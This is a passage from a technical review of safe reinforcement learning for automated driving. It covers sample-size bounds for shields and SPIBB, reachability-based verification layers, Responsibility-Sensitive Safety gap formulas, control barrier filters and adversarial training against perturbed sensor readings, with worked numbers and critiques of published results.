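N = 32 V² ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) / (ζ² (1 − γ)²)

where V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, applied this to Wet Chicken, a benchmark with 25 states in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 points against a baseline that scores about 30, they needed some 1.8 million observations per state and action.

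Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) derived a tighter bound in *More for Less*. The number of observations it requires for each state-action pair grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. A problem with 100 states still needed over 10 million observations per pair.

Researchers therefore set the threshold by hand. Scholl and colleagues got their best results on Wet Chicken with a threshold of 7. At that value, the formula guarantees only that the loss stays below roughly 4,000 points. Total rewards in the task range from 0 to 80, so the guarantee is useless, although SPIBB may still work well with such a threshold.

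### How many observations a rare crash needs

The shield's guarantee has a similar problem when crashes are rare. With δ at 0.001, reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.0001 takes about 380 million observations of one action in one state, or more than 10,000 hours at ten decisions a second. Waymo's 574 hours of data contain about 21 million steps by the recording cars, across all states and actions.

Much of this requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin whether an event occurs half the time or never. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that better intervals can reduce the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude. The Clopper-Pearson interval, for example, uses the exact distribution of the counts. When no crash has occurred, its upper limit is close to ln(2/δ)/N, so it shrinks as 1/N rather than 1/√N. The table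 compares each method's upper limit on the crash probability after N observations without a crash, with δ = 0.001.

| Observations without a crash | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.0195 | 0.00076 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00195 | 0.0000076 |

With the exact interval, a limit of 0.0001 takes about 76,000 observations instead of 380 million, which makes the method very demanding for a car rather than infeasible. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals exist but say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

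This requirement is still demanding because all 76,000 observations must come from the same state and action. The car-following task has three state variables. If each has 50 possible values and the car can choose among seven accelerations, there are 875,000 pairs of state and action. Waymo's 21 million steps would provide an average of 24 observations per pair, even if every step were car following. Most observations would come from ordinary situations, so dangerous ones would have few or none.

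Merging similar states would raise the counts, but a car 10 m behind its leader would then have the same crash probability as a car 20 m behind. What happens next would also depend on details that the merged state omits, so the intervals would be invalid.

The limit of 0.0001 is also not strict. If a crash were possible at every decision, it would allow one every 17 minutes on average. The shield avoids this only because it starts from a list of which transitions are possible. A car 50 m behind its leader cannot hit it within a tenth of a second, so the probability of that transition is exactly zero and does not have to be estimated from data. Someone has to supply the list, because recordings without crashes do not show when a crash is possible. If the list contained no crashes, the shield would not block anything.

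### Four benchmarks, none of them a road

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four small problems. In the table, θ is the permitted risk. SPIBB may change how often the policy takes an action only if the dataset contains more observations of that action than the number in the last column.

| Benchmark | States | What the agent must avoid | Permitted risk | SPIBB threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
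| Random MDPs | 50 | Five trap states | 0.2 | 3 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Going over the waterfall | 0.2 | 7 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Holes in slippery ice | 0.2 | 3 |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Two randomly moving ghosts | 0.01 | 3 |

The experiments used 1,000 generated datasets for each setting and measured the average reward across all runs and across the worst ten. With little data, the shielded methods generally did better on both measures, usually by more in the worst runs. In Pacman, the worst runs with a shield scored higher than the average run without one, at every dataset size. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods reached similar scores.

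In Frozen Lake, policies trained on small datasets with the shield stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal, like the cautious driving policies that avoid collisions by making little progress. The unshielded policies also missed the goal and sometimes fell in. In the random MDPs, even the shielded methods started with slightly negative rewards, which means they sometimes ended in a trap.

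Part of the improvement with little data probably comes from the shield's list of possible transitions. Standard SPIBB has no such list and estimates everything from the counts. With three observations or fewer, Hoeffding's margin exceeds 1 even at a δ of 0.001, so the interval covers every possible probability. The shield can then rely on little except the list of transitions and the list of unsafe states, so the gains cannot come mainly from precise intervals.

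The formal guarantee presumably covers little of the Pacman result. In states where a ghost could catch Pacman on the next move, an action needs at least 38,000 observations to pass the limit of 0.01. Few of the 117,649 states can have had that many, so much of the result must come from the rule for states where no action passes.

More data can also make the shielded baseline worse, because it narrows the intervals and more actions then pass the fixed limit. Galesloot and colleagues saw this in some benchmarks and chose limits that suit small datasets.

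None of the four benchmarks resembles driving. Pacman comes closest because its hazards move, but the maze has only 49 squares and the ghosts move at random. The state consists of the positions of Pacman and both ghosts, so there are 49³, or about 118,000, combinations. A third ghost would raise the number to 5.8 million. Guillen-Perez's driving policy receives data on 15 other road users, each with a continuous position and velocity.

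The method also assumes that the car's state is always known and that the road behaves as it did when the data were collected.

### A budget for the whole drive

The shield of Galesloot and colleagues limits the risk of each action from that moment on and does not count risks the car has already taken. Suppose that in each of ten states in a row, the policy can choose between a harmless action and one with a 5% chance of an immediate crash. If the permitted risk is 20%, the shield allows the dangerous action every time, because its risk is only 5% if the car acts harmlessly afterwards. A policy that chooses it all ten times has about a 40% chance of crashing.

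Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with a violation budget, the risk still allowed for the rest of the run. If the budget starts at 20%, the first dangerous action reduces it to 15.8% if the car survives. After four such actions, it is 1.8%. The shield permits a fifth dangerous action only about a third of the time, and after that it permits only harmless actions.

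Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, on a robust MDP, every policy their shield permits keeps the risk over the whole run within the limit, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. They also prove that the shield is minimally restrictive, meaning that for every policy that meets the limit, some permitted policy earns at least as much reward. This second property requires solving the worst-case equations exactly, and with an approximate solution it holds only approximately. The safety guarantee extends to the real system if the learned intervals contain the true probabilities.

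The experiments simulated video streaming, a grid with bombs and Pacman, so again they involved no driving. The models used Clopper-Pearson intervals, chosen so that all of them are correct together with 95% confidence. A comparison shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were few or moderate in number. The robust shields met the limit in the tests and earned more as the number of samples grew. Each test result comes from only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, so the case for safety depends more on the proof than on the measurements.

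In a slippery version of Pacman with too few samples, no robust shield could meet the required limit, so the method produced none. Galesloot and colleagues would have kept the least bad action in such a case. A car already in traffic must take some action, but before deployment a clear failure is more useful than a shield whose guarantee does not apply.

The proofs would also hold for intervals computed from recordings, but in their experiments Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator rather than a fixed dataset. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Researchers using recorded traffic cannot choose which states and actions to sample.

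The shield was also tested without a list of possible transitions, using instead an assumed minimum probability for any transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.0001, ruling out an unseen crash takes at least 76,000 observations of each action in each state, at the same δ of 0.001. A crash that is rarer than the assumed minimum can be missing from the model, and the shield then permits the actions that lead to it.

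## Checking each action against the physics of traffic

A shield built from counts needs tens of thousands of observations of an action before it can rule out a rare crash. A verification layer can replace much of that counting with physics. Because a car can brake, accelerate and turn only so hard, the layer can calculate everywhere the surrounding cars could go, however unlikely each movement is. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated this on test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Their method accepts a plan if the space the automated car might occupy never overlaps the space others might occupy.

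As Krasowski (2024) notes in her dissertation, a policy trained with rewards or cost limits alone has no safety guarantee in out-of-distribution states.

### Everywhere another car could be

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, applied the idea to lane changes on German motorways. Their policy receives the distances and relative speeds of up to six surrounding cars within 150 m. It chooses between changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane and continuing straight ahead. Before each choice, the layer does the following:

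1. A program called SPOT calculates the reachable set of every surrounding car from physical limits and traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards on a motorway.
2. For each of the three actions, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and discards those the car could not physically drive.
3. The layer adds full braking to the end of each trajectory. The car never carries out this braking, which only serves to test whether it could still stop safely afterwards.
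4. The layer compares the space the car would occupy with the reachable sets, one time interval after another. It forbids an action if every trajectory for it overlaps a reachable set.
5. The policy picks one of the remaining actions. If none remains, an adaptive cruise control takes over, which stays in the lane and keeps a distance that its designers have proved safe.

Suppose the automated car is driving at 30 m/s and the policy proposes moving into the left lane, where another car is 40 m ahead and travelling at 25 m/s. Assume the other car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, its rear bumper could be anywhere within a 5 m stretch of road. After 2.7 seconds, that stretch is 36 m long and begins 78 m ahead of where the automated car started. At constant speed, the automated car would by then have travelled 81 m, so the layer forbids changing lanes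 at that speed. It does so even though the other driver will almost certainly not brake that hard, because the check ignores probabilities.

### Collisions prevented and goals missed

Krasowski and colleagues trained their policy by trial and error in log replay of 5.1 hours of highD recordings, so this is not offline RL. The layer would work the same way with a policy learned offline, though. In each test, they removed one car from a recording, and the policy had to drive from that car's first position to its last within about 12.5 seconds. They tried an ordinary network and one with a memory of earlier steps.

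| Policy | Scenarios with a collision | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Memory network, no layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary network, no layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Memory network, with layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary network, with layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The layer removed all the collisions counted in the table, but the policies reached the goal less often, by 7.5 percentage points for one network and 21.7 for the other. Average speeds stayed almost identical to those of the human drivers, so the cars were not just driving slowly. With a goal only 12 seconds away, a car that delays a lane change by a few seconds may miss it.

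When Krasowski and colleagues added the layer to policies trained without it, the policies reached the goal in 87% of scenarios and caused no collisions. An engineer can therefore add the layer after training. Removing it is dangerous, however, because policies trained with the layer collided in about a quarter of scenarios when they ran without it. The layer also slowed the average training step from 0.112 to 5.46 seconds, mainly because it needs trajectories for every action, not just the chosen one.

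The collision figures, including the 0.0%, count only crashes that the tested car caused. They leave out cases such as a replayed car running into it from behind, which is reasonable because a car in log replay cannot brake to avoid it.

### An emergency manoeuvre always in reserve

Reachable sets grow so quickly that a check covering several seconds would reject many sensible plans. Pek and Althoff (2021) avoid this problem in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. An ordinary planner, learned or not, proposes a motion based on what other road users will most likely do. The layer then finds the last point on that motion from which the car could still avoid a collision, whatever legal movements the others make, and attaches an emergency manoeuvre called a fail-safe trajectory at that point.

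The emergency manoeuvre has to end in an invariably safe state, from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. For example, the car might be standing still in a permitted place, or following another car at a distance that lets it stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In every planning cycle, the layer tries to verify a new intended motion together with its emergency manoeuvre. If verification succeeds, the car may drive the new plan. If it fails, the car continues with the previous plan, whose emergency manoeuvre has already been verified. The car therefore always has a verified emergency manoeuvre available, and it can return to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes.

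The manoeuvre can be braking or swerving. The test car could brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², each after a delay of 0.3 seconds. At 12.5 m/s, it needs 23 m to stop in front of a stationary obstacle. Moving sideways one lane width (3.5 m) takes 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels 15 m forward. Swerving can therefore begin later than braking, provided the next lane is free.

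Pek and Althoff made 127 test drives in a BMW, with foam dummies or simulated road users as hazards. For one test, they wrote a malicious planner that aimed for random speeds, steered in random waves and ignored a foam car in the lane. The verification layer let the car follow this planner for seven seconds, then stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In the examples they report in detail, each verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving.

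Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff brought the approach to wider notice with *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, they tested it in simulations built from recorded drives in Munich. The software looked three to six seconds ahead and prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, objected that a simulation leaves out unpredictable road surfaces and unexpected events. The BMW drives partly address this objection because they used a real car on a real road, although the hazards were not real.

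Both studies date from around 2020, and researchers have since extended the method to harder settings. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended it to intersections in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. Wang and Althoff gave the learned policy a fail-safe trajectory of the kind used in the BMW. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes driving decisions, and the layer checks them one by one until it verifies one. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car follows a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback exists for every state that hidden road users could reach.

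Not every recent fallback is verified in advance. *AutoAgent0* (2026) accepts trajectories whose score passes a threshold and brakes if none does. The braking itself does not have to pass the threshold, so it lacks the assurance that a verified trajectory has.

### A formula for the following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replaced the calculation of sets with formulas. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the self-driving technology company Mobileye. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules:

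- Do not hit the car ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

For one car following another, the required gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst about both cars. During the response time the rear car accelerates at a, and afterwards it brakes at only b. The front car brakes at B from the start.

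Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m during its response time and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8 = 120.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 30²/16 = 56.3 m. The required gap is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 m. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Required gap |
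|---|---|
| As above | 79 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 103 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 135 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 19 m |

If the gap falls below the required distance, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". Once the response time is over, the rear car must brake at b or more until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. It need not make an emergency stop. With a gap of 70 m, slowing to 28 m/s would be enough if the front car kept its speed, because the required gap would then be 63 m.

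The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is again by induction. The gap must shrink to the required distance d before it can reach zero. By the definition of d, the proper response at that moment still prevents a collision, however hard the front car brakes within its limit. With several cars nearby, the layer calculates the permitted acceleration for each one and applies the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. RSS is still in use, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on it.

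The parameters matter as much as the proof. In their reward, Krasowski and colleagues defined the safe distance with a response time of 0.32 seconds and braking at 11.5 m/s² for both cars. At 30 m/s, their formula requires a gap of only 9.6 m, an eighth of the distance in the RSS example. Such hard braking needs excellent tyres on a dry road. Both calculations are correct, but a car could keep the shorter distance while violating the longer one for its whole journey.

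Simpler safety layers make no assumptions about braking limits, but they come without a proof of safety. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) enforces a minimum amount of braking that depends on headway and time to collision. At 30 m/s behind a car of equal speed, braking starts when the gap falls below 48 m, and the minimum reaches 35% of full braking at 39 m. Neither threshold depends on how hard the two cars can brake, so the rule doesn't guarantee that they will avoid a collision.

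### A barrier at the edge of the road

Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a car may approach the boundary of its safe set, can also be based on known physics instead of recorded data. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, used them in a filter to keep a car on the road. The filter covers the car with three circles and calculates the distance from each to the left and right road edges. It then makes the smallest change to the policy's acceleration and steering that satisfies six conditions, one for each distance. The calculation takes less than 25 milliseconds.

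The researchers stopped training the policy early to make the test more demanding. The filter kept the policy from ever hitting the road edge in four simulated road layouts. Without the filter, the policy hit the edge an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times per 30-second run in those layouts.

The test was small and contained no other vehicles, so this result can be easy to overrate. Five runs in each layout add up to ten minutes of driving. Even with no collisions in that time, the true rate could be as high as 18 an hour. The simulated car was 16 cm long and could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², several times what a road car can do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that where the road edge changes abruptly, the car may have no action that satisfies all the conditions, especially if its control limits are tight. They suggest treating other vehicles as additional boundaries, but those boundaries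 would move.

### Are these layers too cautious?

The most common objection to such layers is that a car that prepares for every possibility will hardly move. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the transport researcher Benjamin Heydecker called the Munich method "safe to the point of conservatism" and expected low speeds and stop-go driving. John McDermid, a safety engineer, noted that in one of the published examples the car would be on its fail-safe path more than half the time, and added that a car that keeps slowing down can be a danger to others. The goals missed by Krasowski's policies also suggest too much caution, and the researchers report that their car drove more cautiously than people do, especially in dense traffic. The 79 m gap at 30 m/s in the RSS example is a headway of 2.6 seconds, twice the 1.3 seconds that Zhu and colleagues found most common among human drivers.

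Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17 km route into Munich in afternoon traffic, then calculated when their layer would have overruled the human driver. On the drive with the most interventions, it would have intervened in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). They judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 (0.87% of all checks) were unnecessary. Most of those occurred because the software lacked right-of-way rules, and about a quarter because of numerical failures. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

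These figures suggest that much of the overcaution comes from gaps in the software, which engineers can fix. But 54 unnecessary interventions in about 23 minutes is more than two a minute, even if several belonged to the same situation. The driver also had the right of way on most of the route, and because the layer never controlled the car, the test cannot show how its interventions would have changed the traffic. The layer would intervene more often with a learned policy that proposed riskier actions than a human driver does.

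Other researchers try to make the calculation itself less pessimistic. *DualShield* (2026) treats driving as a game in which the car can respond to each move of the other driver. Many reachable-set methods instead assume that everyone's movements are fixed in advance, which rules out states from which the car could still escape. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) argues that exact sets take too long to compute on the road and that faster approximations overestimate the risk, so it proposes calculating the sets with a neural network. But if the network underestimates a set, the layer may approve an unsafe action.

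*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, infers the acceleration and braking limits in RSS from recorded trajectories. This makes the limits more realistic for ordinary traffic, but because recordings contain few emergency stops, the limits may be lower than what drivers can do in an emergency. The safety proof fails when a driver exceeds them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, because the parameters determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. Assuming higher limits makes the guarantee hold more often but slows traffic.

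### What "provably safe" means

These proofs show only that the car will not cause a collision, not that no collision will occur. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded on all sides. It cannot stop a neighbour from steering into it, and could avoid such situations only by staying parked. Pek and Althoff claim that if a collision does happen, they can show that another road user broke the rules.

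The cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley objected that this is little comfort to a victim's family if the car could have avoided the crash by anticipating predictable rule-breaking. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) also points out that, under RSS, a driver can be held responsible for departing from the proper response even when doing so helped others.

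The guarantee that the car causes no collision holds only under assumptions, which fall into three groups.

The safety guarantee holds only if other drivers stay within the assumed physical limits and obey the traffic rules in the model. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on common-sense behaviour, but their own guarantee also depends on other drivers, who must behave legally. Their prediction does adjust when an individual road user is seen to break a rule. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) likewise notes that the RSS proof places conditions on all traffic participants, not only on the automated car. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that if others break the rules, the emergency manoeuvre may itself cause a collision. The safe end state is also an assumption,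 since a car standing still on a motorway is not safe.

The methods also differ in what the car itself may do to avoid a crash. Chrisley understood the Munich system to allow only legal trajectories, even if a harmless traffic violation would prevent a serious crash. Mobileye says the fifth rule of RSS requires the car to swerve across a lane marking to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

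The car must be able to brake as hard as the model assumes, and the car ahead must not brake harder than the model assumes. In the RSS example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 11 m more than it has and hits the stationary front car at 9.5 m/s. An icy road or worn tyres on the rear car can have a similar effect.

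**Perception.** The layer needs the position of every relevant road user, to within a known error. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) relaxes part of this requirement by also calculating reachable sets for road users who might be hidden from view. That does not help if the sensors miss a visible car or report the wrong distance. McDermid expects the policy and the layer to share sensors to save money, so one false reading could produce an unsafe action and also lead the layer to approve it.

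## Training against disturbed sensor readings behind a safety mask

In *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) combined adversarial training with a verification layer. They trained a policy against an opponent that disturbs its sensor readings, and they placed a safety mask, based on the RSS following distance, between the policy and the car. The car never collided in their highway simulations, even under attack. The method is not offline RL, because the policy learned by trial and error in a simulator.

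### Acting on a false reading

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem mathematically. The car is in a true state s, but the policy receives a reading ŝ, which an opponent picks from a set B(s) of permitted readings. The policy chooses an action based on ŝ, but the car's next state depends on s and that action. If the gap to the car ahead is 10 m and the permitted error is 2 m, the opponent can report any gap from 8 to 12 m.

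Training against disturbed sensor readings is a different problem from the interval MDP behind the shield of Galesloot and colleagues, where the readings are correct and the opponent picks the probabilities of what happens next. Researchers call both "robust reinforcement learning", and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing them.

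For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the worst possible readings obeys a recursive equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × expected value of [r + γ V(s′)]

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the correct values, but finding the best policy is harder. In their example with three states, the best ordinary policy takes one action in the first state and a different action in the other two. If an opponent always reports a wrong state, this policy receives no reward, while a policy that acts at random still receives some. In some problems no policy is the best in every state, so a policy that does better in one state does worse in another.

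They also bound the damage. Let D be the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted reading can cause. The loss of total reward is then at most

2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × r_max × D

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. This bound is the reason for penalizing policies whose actions change with small errors, and most of the methods below do so. As a guarantee it is weak. With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of D is about 19,800 r_max, while total rewards can only range from −100 to 100 r_max. The bound is therefore informative only if no false reading shifts the probabilities by more than about 1%. A small D also says nothing about how good the policy was to begin with. A policy that accelerates whatever it observes has a D of zero.

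Zhang and colleagues found that adding disturbed readings to the training data often made training unstable or barely helped, and that penalizing D directly worked better.

### The opponent and the mask

The policy of He and colleagues receives 15 numbers: the distances and relative speeds of six surrounding vehicles, and the car's own speed, acceleration and lane. Its five possible actions are to change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, keep its speed, accelerate at 1.47 m/s² or brake at 2 m/s².

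The opponent is a second network with two outputs. One is a bounded error added to the readings. The other is a list of five probabilities, one per action, which stands for unexpected changes in how the car and the traffic respond. The two networks play a game in which the policy maximizes and the opponent minimizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ r + β × [α × Σₐ Δ(a) Q(s, a) − (1 − α) × shift]

Here Δ(a) is the opponent's probability for action a, "shift" measures how much the false reading changes the policy's action probabilities, and the weights α and β are fixed. In this zero-sum game, the opponent gains by finding readings that change the policy's decision, and the policy gains by becoming less sensitive to them.

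The term with Δ works less directly. Suppose the Q-values are 5 for braking, 4 for keeping speed and −2 for accelerating. The opponent puts all its weight on accelerating, so the term is −2. Because this term also enters the Q-value targets, states where a single wrong action would be disastrous lose value, and the policy learns to avoid them. During training, the car acts on correct readings. False readings enter only through the formula, and the policy doesn't have to drive with them until the tests.

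The mask calculates the RSS distance to each neighbouring vehicle, using a version of the formula in which braking builds up gradually. It sets the probability of an action to zero as follows:

- accelerating, if the gap ahead is too short
- braking, if the gap behind is too short
- changing lanes, if a gap in the target lane is below a somewhat larger distance

The mask is weaker than RSS. When the car ahead is closer than the required distance, RSS requires braking, but the mask only rules out accelerating. If the car behind is also too close, the mask even blocks braking. The hardest braking available is 2 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs 225 m to stop. The proof that an RSS car never hits the car ahead therefore doesn't apply to the mask, and He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future work.

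### No collisions, for reasons that are hard to separate

He and colleagues trained five policies with each method, running every policy through 400 training drives of up to 200 seconds in medium traffic. They then tested the policies in light, medium and dense traffic, with and without false readings from the trained opponent. The table compares their method with three standard algorithms (D3QN, PPO and SAC) and with OARL, an earlier method by He, Lv and others that trains against false readings but has no mask. The collision counts are averages over groups of ten drives and never exceed ten, so they are probably collisions per ten drives.

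| Method | Medium traffic | Medium, attacked | Dense traffic | Dense, attacked | Speed in dense traffic, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 1.02 | 4.68 | 2.84 | 6.24 | 21.8 m/s |
| PPO | 1.32 | 9.02 | 4.24 | 9.92 | 30.1 m/s |
| SAC | 0.28 | 4.14 | 0.72 | 6.42 | 25.8 m/s |
| OARL | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.18 | 1.58 | 31.7 m/s |
| He and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.9 m/s |

The car was almost as fast as the fastest alternative, so it did not avoid collisions by driving slowly. If each of the five policies made 100 drives per condition, the true collision rate could still be about 0.6% per drive, even with no collisions in 500 drives.

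The study has no ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. The closest substitute is OARL, which shows roughly what adversarial training achieves without a mask. Attacks hardly affected OARL's collision count, but it crashed in about a fifth of the drives in dense traffic even with undisturbed readings. The mask probably prevented such crashes. However, the study includes no test of the mask with an ordinary policy, so adversarial training may have contributed little to the zero collision count.

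The effect of attacks on the new policy is also suspiciously small. In dense traffic, attacks shifted the action probabilities of the standard algorithms by 0.22 to 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 1, those of OARL by about 0.001, and those of the new policy by about 0.000000000002. A policy that has learned to interpret its readings well could have such a score, but so could one that chooses to accelerate almost everywhere and relies on the mask to block unsafe actions. He and colleagues do not report how often the mask intervened.

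They also tested the highway policies on a motorway entry, which none of the policies had seen in training. Their own policy merged successfully in every drive, with or without attacks, while OARL's success rates were 100% and 99%. The new policy's main advantage there was speed, at 24 m/s compared with OARL's 17 m/s.

The physical experiment used a small, slow robot vehicle called Hunter in an empty 8 by 8 m laboratory space. Halfway through each run of 150 steps, the opponent began to disturb the readings. All five D3QN policies, all five SAC policies, four of the five PPO policies and one of the five OARL policies then turned off the straight line, but none of the five new policies did. Because there was nothing in the room to hit, the experiment tests only whether false readings change the decision. The new policy's probability of accelerating was practically 100% before and during the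 attack, which is sensible in an empty room but reveals little about how it would respond to traffic.

### An opponent that wants only crashes

Two later studies from Beijing Jiaotong University changed the game between the car and its opponent. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a zero-sum opponent has the wrong goal. Their simulated car earns v/15 points per step, where v is its speed in m/s, and loses 1 point in a collision. A drive lasts up to 30 steps. Slowing the car from 13 to 5 m/s for all 30 steps reduces its total reward by 16 points, while a crash on the last step reduces it by only 1. An opponent trained to lower the car's total reward may therefore learn to cause delays rather than collisions.

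Fan and colleagues therefore reward the opponent only for collisions, so the game is no longer zero-sum. At each step, the opponent picks a target acceleration for the car. A search along the policy network's gradient then finds the permitted reading that brings the policy's output closest to that target. Because the opponent is trained by reinforcement learning, it can learn a series of disturbances that each have little effect. In one drive that the researchers examined in detail, the comparison policies collided after several small disturbances.

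The driving policy learns under two constraints. The actions it chooses from correct readings must have a low collision risk according to the opponent's Q-values, and the actions it chooses from false readings must stay close to those it would choose from the correct ones.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, added a limit on how often the opponent may attack. In their method, CARRL, it may disturb at most 5 of the 30 steps, so it also has to learn when an attack does the most harm. Attacked steps are therefore rare in the training data, so Wei and colleagues store them separately and draw half of every training batch from them.

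Both studies simulate a left turn across oncoming traffic, in which the policy controls only acceleration. The next table gives the share of test drives with a collision. Disturbance sizes are in the units of the network's inputs, which neither study converts to metres. If CARRL's distances were scaled by its 200 m sensing range, a disturbance of 0.05 would mean 10 m.

| Largest disturbance | Fan and colleagues | SAC in the same study | CARRL | SAC in the same study |
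|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.8% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 0.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.03 | 25.5% | 64.6% | 3.7% | 56.7% |
| 0.05 | 12.8% | 93.5% | 4.4% | 87.0% |
| 0.07 | not tested | not tested | 38.7% | 90.8% |

Training against attacks clearly helps when the disturbances are large, but at 0.01 plain SAC did better than Fan and colleagues' policy. Their policy also collided less at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because an opponent with a larger limit can still use every smaller disturbance. Either the two rows describe separately trained policies, or the opponent missed some of the best attacks at 0.05. CARRL's protection seems to drop sharply between 0.05 and 0.07, so it is of little use when the size of the real errors is unknown.

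The gains in the two studies' summaries are measured differently. CARRL's "at least 22.66%" reduction in collisions is in percentage points, from 61.3% for the best alternative at 0.07 to 38.7% for CARRL. The 27.9% improvement reported by Fan and colleagues is a relative increase in the success rate, from 68.2% to 87.2%. The two methods can't be ranked, since even the undisturbed SAC policy performed differently in the two studies.

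Without attacks, CARRL's caution made it slower than PPO. It averaged 11.0 m/s and PPO averaged 13.0 m/s, and neither collided. Limiting the attacks during training seems to help. Wei and colleagues trained another version against an opponent that could attack at every step, and it collided more often than CARRL when there were no attacks, under limited attacks and even under the constant attacks it had trained for. They think it saw too few correct readings during training to learn normal driving. Under constant attack, CARRL completed slightly fewer turns than this version, so in some cases it avoided a collision but didn't finish the drive.

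Fan and colleagues' results also cast doubt on measuring robustness by how little a policy's actions change. Among the comparison policies, one trained with the TD3 algorithm reacted least to small errors in five sampled states, yet their opponent made it collide in 76.5% of drives at a disturbance of 0.05. Small changes in each action can add up over a drive, and a policy that hardly reacts to errors may also react too little to real danger.

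Neither study uses a verification layer, and both train by interaction in a simulator.

### Policies trained on recordings

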